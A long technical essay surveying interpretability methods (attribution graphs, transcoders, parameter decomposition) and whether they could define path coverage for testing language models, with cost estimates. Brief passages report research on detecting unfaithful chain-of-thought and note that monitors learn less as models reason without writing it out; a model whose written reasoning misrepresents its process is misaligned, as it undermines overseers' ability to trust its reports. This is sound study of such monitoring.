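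The graphs also omit silent features, which can matter as much as active ones. In the four-neuron network, the output was 1 because s was silent. Similarly, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default but suppressed by the name of a well-known person. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. A graph for the Jordan prompt alone wouldn't have included these features, even though the model answers only because they are silent.

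### How many prompts the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a judgement by people who were looking for interesting mechanisms, so it isn't an accuracy rate. A graph they found unsatisfying may still have been correct about what it showed. They describe their published examples as a biased sample and believe that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

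A method that explains a quarter of prompts can be useful to a researcher, who can choose the prompts, but a coverage criterion has to assign every test to some unit. If three quarters of the graphs leave out the important step, the coverage score will mostly reflect differences in the parts the method happens to capture.

Lindsey and colleagues are similarly cautious about using the method in safety audits. They think it would very likely miss the computation that matters, so finding no problem would be only slight evidence that a model is safe.

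Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues later worked with researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode to replicate and extend the method.

### Parallel routes and backups

Most of the graphs contain several routes to the same output, which Lindsey and colleagues describe as the norm. When Haiku completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", one route runs from the name to basketball, while another runs from the word "sport" to sports in general.

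Parallel routes make ablation results hard to interpret, as h1 and h2 did in the four-neuron network. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that ablation can make a feature seem dispensable even though the model uses it. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong, which fits this pattern.

Attribution has an advantage here because calculating the graph doesn't require removing anything. If both routes are active, both appear in the graph. But a backup that becomes active only after the first route fails won't appear, since the graph contains only features that were active on the original run. Ameisen and colleagues mention this kind of self-correction as one reason an ablation might have less effect than a graph predicts.

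An intervention can also mislead in the opposite way. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which researchers changed a model's answer by editing its activations along a single direction. One part of that direction varied with the concept but had no connection to the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally dormant. The edit passed a signal from the first part to the second and so changed the answer through a route the model hadn't been using. Khakzar and colleagues found the same problem in pruned image classifiers, where previously inactive neurons produced the output after pruning. A convincing check should therefore show both that the intervention changes the output and that the proposed route was active beforehand.

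### Whether another graph would fit as well

Several explanations can fit the same behaviour equally well. Statisticians call an explanation identifiable if enough data would single it out. Suppose a model has only processed red squares and blue circles. A feature for "red" and a feature for "square" would be active on the same inputs, so more data of this kind could not determine which one the model uses.

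In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) consider identifiability critical to understanding why interpretability research is prone to false discoveries. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning its brain. A standard analysis found regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it hadn't corrected for the number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues point out that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A sparse autoencoder is similar to a transcoder, but it reconstructs a layer's activations instead of imitating the layer's computation.

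They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives. An attribution graph could be tested against the graph of a randomly initialised model, for example. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that features from trained and random models have received similar interpretability scores in several settings, so readable features alone are weak evidence. The Sacramento experiment is harder to dismiss this way, because a random network wouldn't have learned any capitals.

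The choice of transcoder also changes the graph. Ameisen and colleagues traced the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with two kinds. The transcoder that handled each layer separately produced a path of seven steps, all Copenhagen features that activated one another. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features in the first layer. Both versions match the model's output exactly once the error terms are added, so comparing outputs doesn't show which is better. The merged version is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it may hide steps the model really takes. If a coverage criterion counted paths, even the length of a path would depend on the transcoder.

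### Features that change with the training data

Even transcoders of the same kind could produce different features after different training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a sparse autoencoder's features depend on the amount of training data. It compared the features of autoencoders trained on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, with those of a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million.

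Each feature has a direction it reads and a direction it writes. Ghosh and colleagues paired the features of the two autoencoders one to one, first by the directions they read and then by the directions they write. Two features are a strict match if they are partners in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The table gives results for two designs, BatchTopK and ReLU, which differ in how they keep most features inactive.

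| Training tokens | Same partner, BatchTopK | Strict match, BatchTopK | Strict match, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The columns for BatchTopK show how much the result depends on what counts as the same feature. Having the same partner is a weak requirement. In one pair that met it, the first feature responded to medical words, especially about cancer, and its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

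The autoencoders differed much less in performance than in their features. With 25 or 50 million tokens, they generally reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference did. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that another training run would find the same features.

Independent runs may agree even less. The paper lists the index numbers of three matched pairs of features, and in two pairs the number is the same in both autoencoders. This would be very unlikely by chance, so the runs probably started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose, whom Ghosh and colleagues cite, found substantially different features when they changed only the random starting point.

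Later research partly addresses this concern. According to Ghosh and colleagues, it found that the unstable features carry little of the information needed for reconstruction and fall into groups that together span much the same directions in every run. If so, a group of features could be a more stable coverage unit than a single feature.

None of these results come from transcoders, which may behave differently. The cross-layer transcoders were trained on more data, about 3 billion tokens for the research model and 16 billion for Haiku, but they also had far more features. They had roughly 300 and 530 tokens per feature, compared with at least 760 in the 50-million-token runs. It isn't clear that this ratio is what matters, but the larger totals don't show that the features are reproducible.

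If features do vary between training runs, retraining the transcoder could change a test suite's coverage score, as rerunning k-means can for Importance-Driven Coverage.

### A change of priorities

Two leading interpretability teams have since moved away from trying to explain everything a model does. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and six colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on safety.

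Anthropic's team made a similar announcement a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that the team had long aimed to understand a network's mechanisms fully, by breaking it into interpretable parts and describing how they interact. The team now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors can learn less from their text. Another is the growing need to investigate unwanted behavior by Claude and other systems, since the explanation often depends on what was happening inside the model at the time.

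## What path coverage from attribution graphs would look like

Nobody appears to have published a coverage criterion whose units are attribution graphs or circuits. Among the closest work, *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) studies neuron-based criteria and describes even their use on transformer language models as "largely unexplored". *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) measures how many of a prompt's requirements a set of tests checks, without tracing anything inside the model. Path coverage for language models is therefore hypothetical, but existing methods could supply many of its parts.

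### One program path, many routes through a graph

A program follows one path on each run, but an attribution graph contains many routes, all of which the model uses at once. Suppose a pruned graph has five layers of ten nodes, and every node feeds every node in the next layer. A route from an input token to the output passes through one node per layer, so there are 10^5 = 100,000 routes. Edges in real attribution graphs can also skip layers. If every such edge existed, a route could pass through any one of the ten nodes in a layer or none, giving 11^5 = 161,051 routes.

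If each route were a coverage unit, a single prompt would cover 100,000 units. If influence were spread evenly, each route would account for 0.001% of the total. Counting only the strongest route would ignore nearly everything that led to the answer. An attribution graph is closer to the backward trace in checked coverage, which collects everything that contributed to a value. The coverage unit therefore has to be the whole graph or a summary of it.

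Program paths also leave out the data the program handles. A program that adds one to a number follows the same path for 3 as for 4. In an attribution graph, the same nodes represent both the data and the route. The Dallas prompt goes through features for Texas, and the Oakland prompt goes through features for California. Whoever designs the criterion has to decide whether these count as two paths or one.

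### Exact graphs

The simplest rule is that two prompts follow the same path if their graphs contain the same nodes, but nearly every prompt would then follow a new path. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports that the graph for a short factual prompt on Gemma-2-2B usually has 600 to 5,000 features. Its graph for the Dallas prompt has 1,182 of the transcoder's roughly 2.5 million features. The number of ways to choose that many has more than 4,400 digits, and although most of these sets could never occur, those that do are unlikely to repeat.

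Even a trivial change to the prompt can alter the graph. *WASD* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) put neutral openings that left the model's output unchanged, such as "Note that," in front of factual statements. It then compared the top ten contributing nodes with and without the opening. The average Jaccard distance was 0.26, about what two sets of ten have when they share eight or nine members. If the top ten nodes change this much, sets of a thousand will hardly ever match.

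### Grouped graphs

Putting features with similar roles into groups would make graphs easier to match. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, do this automatically for graphs whose nodes are neurons. They describe each neuron by two lists: how much each input token contributed to its activation, and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output token. For a pair of neurons, let a be the cosine similarity of their input lists and c that of their output lists, with negative values set to zero. The similarity of the two neurons on one prompt is

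```
s = 2·a·c / (a + c)
```

This is the harmonic mean, which is high only if both numbers are high. With a = 0.9 and c = 0.1, it is 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.5. Arora and colleagues average s over the prompts on which both neurons appear, then use a standard clustering algorithm to sort the neurons into groups. They choose the number of groups by hand.

One experiment on a set of questions about state capitals used 64 groups of neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On the question about Dallas, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting most groups to zero had little effect, but setting the group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero lowered the probability of "Austin" to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. With the group for the first token of a capital city set to zero, the model answered "Texas".

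Some groups clearly matter, but the boundaries between them are weak. The silhouette score, which is close to 1 for well-separated clusters, was 0.19 with 64 groups and 0.07 with 16, so another reasonable clustering might put many neurons in different groups. The groups also depend on the prompts used to compute them, so adding tests to a suite could change the units that coverage counts.

Birardi and Paulo use fixed rules instead. A language model writes four or five short probe prompts about the same concepts as the original prompt, and their program records the token on which each feature is most active. One feature seemed to respond to the word "is" on the Dallas prompt, but on the probes it was most active on "is", "the" or "as", in each case just before the word "capital", so the rules named it "Say (capital)".

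The rules put 458 of the 1,182 features into eight groups, which carry 53% of the influence from the prompt to the output. Five handmade groups, with 21 features in all, carry 30%. A criterion based on the eight groups would leave out almost half of the influence on the output.

To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo suppressed those for one item, such as a city and its state, and amplified the groups for another. They then checked whether the model gave the second item's answer. The table compares the results with two controls, one using features chosen only for having the same total influence and the other using random features from the same layers.

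| Question | Pairs | Answer changed, groups | Answer changed, equal influence | Answer changed, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 4.2% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 7.1% | 1.1% |

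These results come from the best of several combinations of groups and strengths, but the results for random features come from a similar search. The gap is therefore good evidence that the groups capture something the model can use. The gap varies a great deal by subject, so a coverage score based on such groups would be more informative for some subjects than for others.

Whether Dallas and Oakland share a path depends on how the groups are named. Groups named for individual states, such as "Texas" and "California", produce fifty paths for the fifty states, although the model may take the same two steps each time. If the groups are instead named for roles, such as "city", "state" and "capital", all the states share one path. This is closer to a path through a program, but it would hide a fault that affects only one state. Birardi and Paulo had to specify these roles themselves for each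 kind of question, and no list of roles exists for open-ended prompts.

### Sets of neurons that are enough for the answer

A path class could also consist of the few nodes sufficient to produce the answer. To find them, Yu and colleagues delete or replace words in the prompt and record each node's highest activation and average contribution over the edited versions. Starting with the largest contributor, they fix nodes at 6.5 times their highest activation and measure the share of edited prompts that still give the original next token. They keep a node only if it raises this share, stop when the share reaches 90%, and then remove any unnecessary nodes. Yu and colleagues call the nodes neurons, but they are presumably transcoder features, since they come from attribution graphs of Gemma-2-2B.

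The resulting sets are small and fairly stable. They averaged 1.5 nodes for film review sentiment and 2.8 for factual statements. Fixing these nodes preserved the output about 92% of the time for reviews and 93% for facts, compared with 46% and 48% when fixing the three largest contributors from the original graph. Neutral openings changed the small sets by an average Jaccard distance of 0.05 for reviews and 0.10 for facts.

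However, a set of nodes that can force an output isn't necessarily what normally produces it. Yu and colleagues used a few Chinese prompts to search for nodes that keep the model writing in Chinese, then fixed those nodes while the model completed English sentences. The model wrote 89.4% of the completions in Chinese. The nodes had presumably done little on the English prompts until the researchers forced them on, so they can change the output language but don't show how the model normally handles those prompts.

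Yu and colleagues warn that too large a multiplier would reduce the method to identifying which output a single neuron is most associated with. This may already be happening with 1.5 nodes per set on a task with two answers. If so, the path classes would be little more than the answers, which a tester could count directly.

Redundancy can also make a run's class depend on the search order. On the input (1,1,1), fixing either h1 or h2 at 1 is enough to keep the four-neuron network's output at 1. The search would return whichever it tried first, so two testers could put the same run in different classes.

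### Components of the weights

Parameter decomposition splits up a model's weights instead of its activations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes an early version, and Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extend it to a complete, though small, language model. They write each weight matrix W approximately as a sum of simple components:

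```
W ≈ Σ_c  u_c · v_cᵀ
```

Component c reads the direction v_c from the incoming activations and writes the direction u_c. A second network estimates each component's causal importance at each token, from 0 to 1. At 0, removing all or part of the component doesn't change the model's output. Training favours decompositions in which few components are important and the unimportant ones can be removed in any combination. The 2025 method tried random combinations, while Bushnaq and colleagues also search for the combinations that change the output most.

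Their model has four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition has 9,972 components in use, of which an average of 205 are important at any one token. Coverage could then be

```
   components that are important on at least one test
   --------------------------------------------------
                         9,972
```

This measures single components rather than paths, since 205 components again have far too many possible combinations to list. But it has a fixed denominator and shares a useful property with ordinary coverage. A programmer can delete code that no test runs without changing any test's result. Similarly, if unimportant components really can be removed in any combination, a tester should be able to delete every uncovered component without much changing the model's output on any test.

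Bushnaq and colleagues use an extreme case to show why the components must be removable in any combination. Suppose a decomposition had one component for each input, built to reproduce the model's output on that input alone. Removing all the other components at once would leave that output unchanged, so the decomposition would look perfect even though it was only a lookup table. Each new test would also cover exactly one new unit, as with exact graphs. Requiring that the components be removable in any combination rules this out, because they would interfere with each other whenever some of them were left in.

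The requirement holds only partly in practice. With every component of zero importance removed, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. A 20-step search for damaging combinations produced a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original output, and a 320-step search produced 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues don't aim for complete robustness, since a search can exploit random noise in unused components, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

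Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, apply a related method to models as large as Qwen-3-8B and compare it with other decompositions on one weight matrix in each of three models. To test components from Gemma-2-2B, they gave a language model five texts, four on which one component was important and one on which a different component was important. The language model picked out the odd text 62% of the time for their components and 20% of the time, the chance rate, for components found with the method of Bushnaq and colleagues. But Cao and colleagues left out the training terms that make components separately removable, because these had mixed or negative effects, so there is less reason to expect that deleting uncovered components would leave the test results unchanged.

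| Unit | Possible units | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Exact graph | Too many to list | Nearly every prompt is new |
| Pattern of groups | 256 with eight groups, 1.8 × 10^19 with 64 | The groups depend on the prompts and on the researchers' choices |
| Sufficient set | Unknown | The set may reflect the answer, not how the model reached it |
| Weight component | 9,972 in one small model | Uncovered components still affect the output |

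### Why a similarity threshold doesn't define path classes

Instead of requiring an exact match, a tester might treat two graphs as the same path if their Jaccard similarity is at least 0.5. Suppose three prompts have the graphs

```
A = {p, q, r, s}
B = {q, r, s, t}
C = {r, s, t, u}
```

A and B share three of five nodes, so their similarity is 0.6. The same is true of B and C. A and C share only two of six, so their similarity is 0.33. A therefore matches B and B matches C, but A doesn't match C, so the rule doesn't determine how many paths there are.

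One way to settle this is to compare each new graph with the first member of every existing class, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. In the order A, B, C, B joins A's class and C starts a second one. In the order B, A, C, both later graphs join B's class, so there is only one. Merging all graphs linked by a chain of matches removes this dependence, but adding B to a suite with only A and C then reduces the number of classes from two to one. Kim and colleagues' requirements for a coverage criterion rule out both order dependence and a score that falls when a test is added.

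A tester can avoid both problems by choosing a set of reference graphs in advance and assigning each new graph to the nearest one. Neuron Path Coverage similarly fixes its abstract paths before testing starts. But every graph then falls into some class, however unusual it is. The tester would need an extra class for graphs far from every reference, and the prompts that produced those graphs could have nothing else in common.

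### A percentage of what?

A coverage percentage also needs the total number of classes. The code of a program with twenty decisions in sequence gives an upper limit of about a million paths, but a language model's weights give no useful limit of this kind. Reference graphs have to come from some collection of prompts, so the list of classes will omit any kind of processing that those prompts never trigger.

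Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, accept this limitation in Feature Activation Coverage, a measure for choosing training data. They use a sparse autoencoder to find the features active in a large reference collection, and a language model to pick those relevant to the task. Their measure is

```
      relevant features active in the chosen data
   --------------------------------------------------
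   relevant features active in the reference collection
```

As written, the ratio could exceed 1, because the chosen data may activate relevant features that the reference collection doesn't. Counting only features active in both would fix this. Coverage had a correlation of 0.95 with performance after training. Training on 2,000 examples written to activate missing features roughly matched training on a dataset of 300,000 on an instruction-following test. This suggests that a reference collection can provide a useful denominator, but only for single features and a particular task.

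Statistics offers a way to do without a list of classes. The Good-Turing estimate, which ecologists use to judge how many animals belong to species they haven't yet seen, gives the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind:

```
                           classes seen exactly once
chance of a new class  ≈  ---------------------------
                              prompts sampled
```

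If a tester samples 10,000 prompts and finds 400 classes that occur only once, the next prompt has about a 4% chance of belonging to a new class. If the tester picked one of the 10,000 prompts at random and treated it as the last, there would be a 4% chance that no earlier prompt belonged to its class. Another prompt from the same source should be about as likely to be new.

The tester could then report that the classes seen so far account for about 96% of ordinary use. Most classes could still be unseen, because the remaining 4% of use could consist of 40,000 classes that each occur once in a million prompts, and some of them might be dangerous. The estimate also depends on how graphs are grouped into classes. If only identical graphs counted as the same class, nearly all of the 10,000 graphs would occur only once, so the chance of a new class would stay near 100% however long the tester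 continued.

The calculation assumes that prompts are drawn independently from the same source. Adaptive search, which most coverage-guided test generators use, breaks this assumption by choosing later tests based on the results of earlier ones. A search for unfamiliar graphs might find 3,000 classes once each in 10,000 prompts. The formula would then give 30%, far above the rate in ordinary use. A search that makes small changes to successful prompts can instead make the estimate too low. If it reaches every class it finds at least twice, no class occurs exactly once and the estimate is zero, even if most classes remain undiscovered.

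A tester could avoid this by using adaptive search to look for faults and a separate random sample of real prompts to estimate what is missing. The estimate would still apply only to people who use the model as those in the sample did, not to an attacker who looks for unusual prompts.

### Whether graphs contain information about errors

Sorting tests by their attribution graphs is useful only if the graphs are connected with the model's mistakes. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues tested for this connection in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2026), which treats an attribution graph as something like a program's execution trace. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve problems in written steps and built a graph for each step, using a transcoder for each layer. They then reduced each graph to statistics, such as the number of active features, the average influence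 of a node and the density of connections, and trained a classifier on these statistics to tell wrong steps from right ones.

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to lines of code written by a version of Gemma-2-2B. The table compares the approach's AUROC with that of the best method that used only output probabilities or hidden states. AUROC is the percentage chance that a method rates a random wrong item as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing gives 50.

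| Items checked | Graph statistics | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in Boolean logic | 75.87 | 58.81 |
| Steps in arithmetic | 92.47 | 76.45 |
| Steps in school maths word problems | 70.17 | 62.55 |
| Lines of Python | 79.89 | 51.42 |
| Lines of Java | 68.06 | 57.52 |
| Lines of C++ | 72.21 | 59.07 |

The graphs clearly contain information about errors, but much of it doesn't seem to come from paths. When Zhao and colleagues left out the statistics on connections and paths, the arithmetic score fell only from 92.47 to 90.89. When they left out the statistics on the activation and influence of single nodes, it fell to 88.31. They didn't train a classifier on transcoder activations alone, so it isn't clear how much the graph adds.

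The signs of error also differ between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.04 on the word problems, and one trained on the word problems scored 45.77 on Boolean logic, which is worse than guessing. He et al. describe transfer between programming languages as robust, but a classifier trained on C++ scored only 53.18 on Python. Their labels came from GPT-4o rather than from running the code, so their classifier may partly have learned to imitate GPT-4o's judgement.

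Both papers describe correcting a mistake by changing a single feature. In one case, Llama calculated 7 × 14 too early in 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). When Zhao and colleagues set a feature associated with multiplication to zero, the model added 7 to 14 first and reached the right answer, 147. The feature therefore contributed to that mistake, but a few chosen cases don't show how often such a repair would work.

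Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, looked for a different failure, in which a model's written reasoning doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. They used reasoning that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Their method builds a small attribution graph for each sentence of the reasoning from a few informative tokens, and a neural network turns each graph into a list of numbers. The method then measures how far these numbers differ from the hidden states for the same sentences, in content and in how the sentences relate to one another.

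The method was right 69% of the time on logic questions and 78% on questions about common misconceptions, compared with 57.5% and 68% for the best earlier methods. Its lead was only 1.4 and 4.2 points on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Removing the network that processes the graphs lowered accuracy to 60% and 67%, so the structure of the graphs seemed to help. Shen and colleagues trained the distance measure on labelled examples, so a large distance indicates that the reasoning resembles known unfaithful cases but doesn't directly measure a mismatch.

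All three methods predict errors rather than measure coverage. A perfect predictor would identify the tests that went wrong, but not the kinds of processing that no test has reached. The statistics are also too coarse to serve as path classes, because a graph for a sum and a graph for a line of poetry could have the same density and number of nodes.

### Right and wrong answers from the same path

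One objection to path coverage is that the same path can produce both right and wrong answers. This happens in ordinary programs too. The web-address function with 6 typed for 16 follows the same path whether its result is right or wrong. Attribution graphs make the problem worse because, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out, they show how strongly one node influenced another but not what function connects them.

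Language models also choose their words partly at random. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt in which an impatient user asks which of five leftover pills to take. They traced the graph at the last token before the reply, then sampled 50 replies, 28% of which gave harmful advice. The same graph therefore preceded both safe and harmful replies. The neurons in the graph did affect the odds, since setting one group of them to zero raised the share of harmful replies to 88%.

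Whether this defeats path coverage depends on how errors are spread over the classes. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts give wrong answers, and the tester tries one prompt from each of ten classes. If those 10 prompts form one class, the tester is certain to find one. If the classes are equal in size and each contains one of them, the chance of finding one is 9.6%, the same as for ten prompts chosen at random.

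The evidence suggests something in between. When Zhao and colleagues plotted their graph statistics in two dimensions, the wrong steps lay within the wider spread of right ones, but some regions contained only right steps. In a study of code, He and colleagues call their results consistent with Zhao's, although they describe the reverse pattern, with correct lines lying within the spread of incorrect ones. In both studies, many classes based on these statistics would contain both correct and incorrect examples.

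One test per class would therefore not be enough. If 28% of the replies in a class are harmful, a single test misses the problem 72% of the time, and ten tests all miss it about 4% of the time. If only 1% are harmful, a tester needs about 300 tests for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful reply.

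## What circuit-level coverage would cost to compute

If a failure is rare within its path class, finding it can take hundreds of tests, so a tester may have to run thousands or millions of prompts. Measuring neuron activity on that many prompts is easy, but building an attribution graph for each one takes far longer, and ablating every neuron on each one is infeasible.

### Single operations

Llama-3.1-8B does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, so a forward pass on a 100-token prompt takes 2 × 8 billion × 100 = 1.6 trillion operations. If an H100, a GPU widely used in data centres, sustains 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of its peak, the pass takes 0.004 seconds.

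Neuron coverage and RACC need only this forward pass. Gradient times activation also needs a backward pass, which takes up to twice as long, for a total of up to 0.012 seconds. Ablation needs a new forward pass for every component, and the model has 1,024 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 458,752 feed-forward neurons. A set of n components has n(n - 1)/2 pairs, so the number of forward passes needed to ablate every pair grows with the square of n.

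| Operation | Forward passes per prompt | Time for one prompt | Time for 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record activations | 1 | 0.004 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Gradient times activation | 1, plus a backward pass | 0.012 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Ablate each head | 1,024 | 4 seconds | 11 hours |
| Ablate each neuron | 458,752 | 31 minutes | 5,100 hours |
| Ablate each pair of heads | 523,776 | 35 minutes | 5,800 hours |
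| Ablate each pair of neurons | 105 billion | 13 years | 133,000 years |

These times are for one GPU and assume that the tester removes a component at all 100 tokens at once. Removing each neuron separately at each token would take 51 hours per prompt. Reusing the results from layers before the ablated one saves only about half of the work.

### Edge attribution patching

Activation patching is a form of ablation that replaces an activation with its value on a similar prompt, such as one with a different name. Researchers often apply it to edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches another. Even GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 0.1 billion parameters, has on the order of 10,000 edges between its larger components, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026), and patching each edge requires a separate forward pass.

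Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these passes with an estimate called edge attribution patching:

```
score of edge e  =  (e_changed - e_original) · ∂L/∂e
```

Here e_original and e_changed are the edge's activations on the two prompts. L is a number that summarises the output, such as the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. Scoring all the edges takes two forward passes and one backward pass. If the replacement value is zero, the score is minus the gradient times the activation.

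The method keeps the edges with the largest scores as the circuit. On two of three tasks, it was better than ACDC, an older method that patches edges one by one, at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand. But on a small model that completes Python documentation, the individual scores explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects of patching (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large as those effects. The method may therefore be good enough to choose edges for a circuit but not to measure what each edge does.

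Like gradient times activation, edge attribution patching (EAP) misses saturated neurons, such as h1 on the input (1,0,0) in the four-neuron network. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over inputs between the two prompts. Between (0,0,0) and (1,0,0), the gradient is 2 when h1 is below one half and 0 when h1 is above it. The average is therefore 1, which gives h1 a score of the right size.

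EAP-IG also helps with redundancy. Along the path from (0,0,0) to (1,1,1), h1 and h2 rise together, and each has a gradient of 2 for the first quarter. Each therefore gets a score of size 0.5, while h3 gets zero. Ablating one neuron at a time gave all three the same score.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared attribution patching with real patching on models of up to 9 billion parameters. It averaged the error over the five components with the largest true effects and expressed it as a share of the range of true effects. On Llama-3.1-8B, this error was about 20% on two tasks and 53% on factual questions. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by the estimate.

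Most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the change, so Zhang and Wang add a term for the curvature of that response. Suppose the output is the square of an activation that patching raises from 1 to 2. The output actually rises by 3, but the gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimate from the gradient alone is 2. The curvature term, half the second derivative times the squared change in the activation, adds the missing 1.

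Applying the correction in five steps reduced Llama's error from 19.8% to 3.5% on one task, but only from 53.2% to 48.7% on factual questions. The single-step version took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours per task on the larger models. Each task had at most 200 prompts, so even the fastest run took at least 43 GPU-seconds per prompt. At that rate, 10,000 prompts would take at least 120 GPU-hours.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) points out that a circuit can be unfaithful when its components are changed together, even if the estimate for each one is accurate. Coverage also has a more practical obstacle, because somebody has to write or generate a matching changed prompt for every test prompt.

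### The cost of attribution graphs

Attribution graphs don't need a second prompt, but they trace the influences between thousands of nodes. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 minutes on one H100 for a simple question to Gemma-3-4B about an image. At that rate, 10,000 inputs would take about 3,300 GPU-hours and a million about 333,000, or 38 years on a single GPU.

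Tracing text prompts can be much faster. Arora and colleagues traced 10,000 short arithmetic prompts on Llama-3.1-8B in about six hours on four H100s, which is 24 GPU-hours, or 8.6 GPU-seconds per prompt. That is about 140 times faster than the image question on a model twice the size. At this rate, a million prompts would take 2,400 GPU-hours.

Several differences probably contribute to the gap. Each image adds 256 tokens to the prompt. Yang and colleagues build their graphs from transcoders with 163,840 features per layer, while Arora and colleagues use the model's own 14,336 neurons per layer. Arora and colleagues also rewrote their software to process several prompts at once. Even so, 8.6 seconds is over 2,000 times as long as the forward pass in the table.

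Graphs built from features also require one-off training, which graphs built from neurons don't. Yang and colleagues trained their transcoders for about 60 hours on eight H100s, or about 480 GPU-hours. Spread over 10,000 inputs, this adds about three minutes of GPU time to each. A tester would probably have to repeat at least part of the training whenever the developer changed the model.

Interpreting a graph can take longer than computing it. Yang and colleagues ran their reference data through the model to see what the roughly 1,000 features in one graph respond to. This took 20 GPU-hours, 60 times as long as computing the graph. Many features would recur in later graphs, so the average time per graph would fall as a tester saved the results. A coverage tool could count features without knowing what they mean, but a tester who wanted to fill a gap would need to know what the missing features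 mean.

### Limits on prompts and graphs

These times apply to short prompts and truncated graphs. Yang and colleagues kept at most 7,500 feature nodes per graph. In their study of generated code, He and colleagues kept at most 8,192 nodes and skipped prompts longer than 550 characters, roughly 140 tokens of English.

An AI agent's transcript, which includes its instructions, the files it read and everything it wrote, can be far longer. Suppose a transcript has 100,000 tokens and an average of 235 features are active on each token, as in the largest Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder.

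| | 140-token prompt | 100,000-token transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Active features | 32,900 | 23.5 million |
| Share that fits in 8,192 nodes | 25% | 0.03% |
| Entries in a table of all feature pairs | 1.1 billion | 550 trillion |

The full table for the transcript would take about 1,100 terabytes at two bytes per entry. With a limit of 8,192 nodes, the graph could hold less than one feature per ten tokens. That might be enough if the agent's next action depended on a few recent lines, but not if it depended on many small pieces of evidence throughout the transcript.

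One graph also explains only one point in the output. If the agent wrote 20,000 of the 100,000 tokens, tracing each of them would take 48 GPU-hours at 8.6 seconds per graph, not counting the extra time for such a long context. He and colleagues reduced the number of graphs by tracing one per line of code. They name computing time as their method's main limitation and suggest tracing only critical points in the logic. For an agent, these could be the tokens where it chooses a tool or decides to stop. Tracing 200 such tokens would take about half an hour, but the tester would have to know in advance which decisions matter.

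### Which circuit problems are intractable

Faster hardware won't help much with some versions of the problem. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proved how hard it is to find various kinds of circuit in multi-layer perceptrons, plain layered networks like the feed-forward parts of a language model. In the table, "intractable" means that, under standard assumptions, no method is fast on every network.

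| Task | For one input | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find at most u neurons that are enough for the output | Intractable (NP-complete) | Intractable, in a class thought to be harder |
| Find at most u neurons whose removal changes the output | Intractable (NP-complete) | Intractable (NP-hard) |
| Count the sets of neurons that are enough | Intractable (#P-complete) | Intractable (#P-hard) |
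| Find a sufficient set of any size and one neuron it can't do without | Fast | Unknown |

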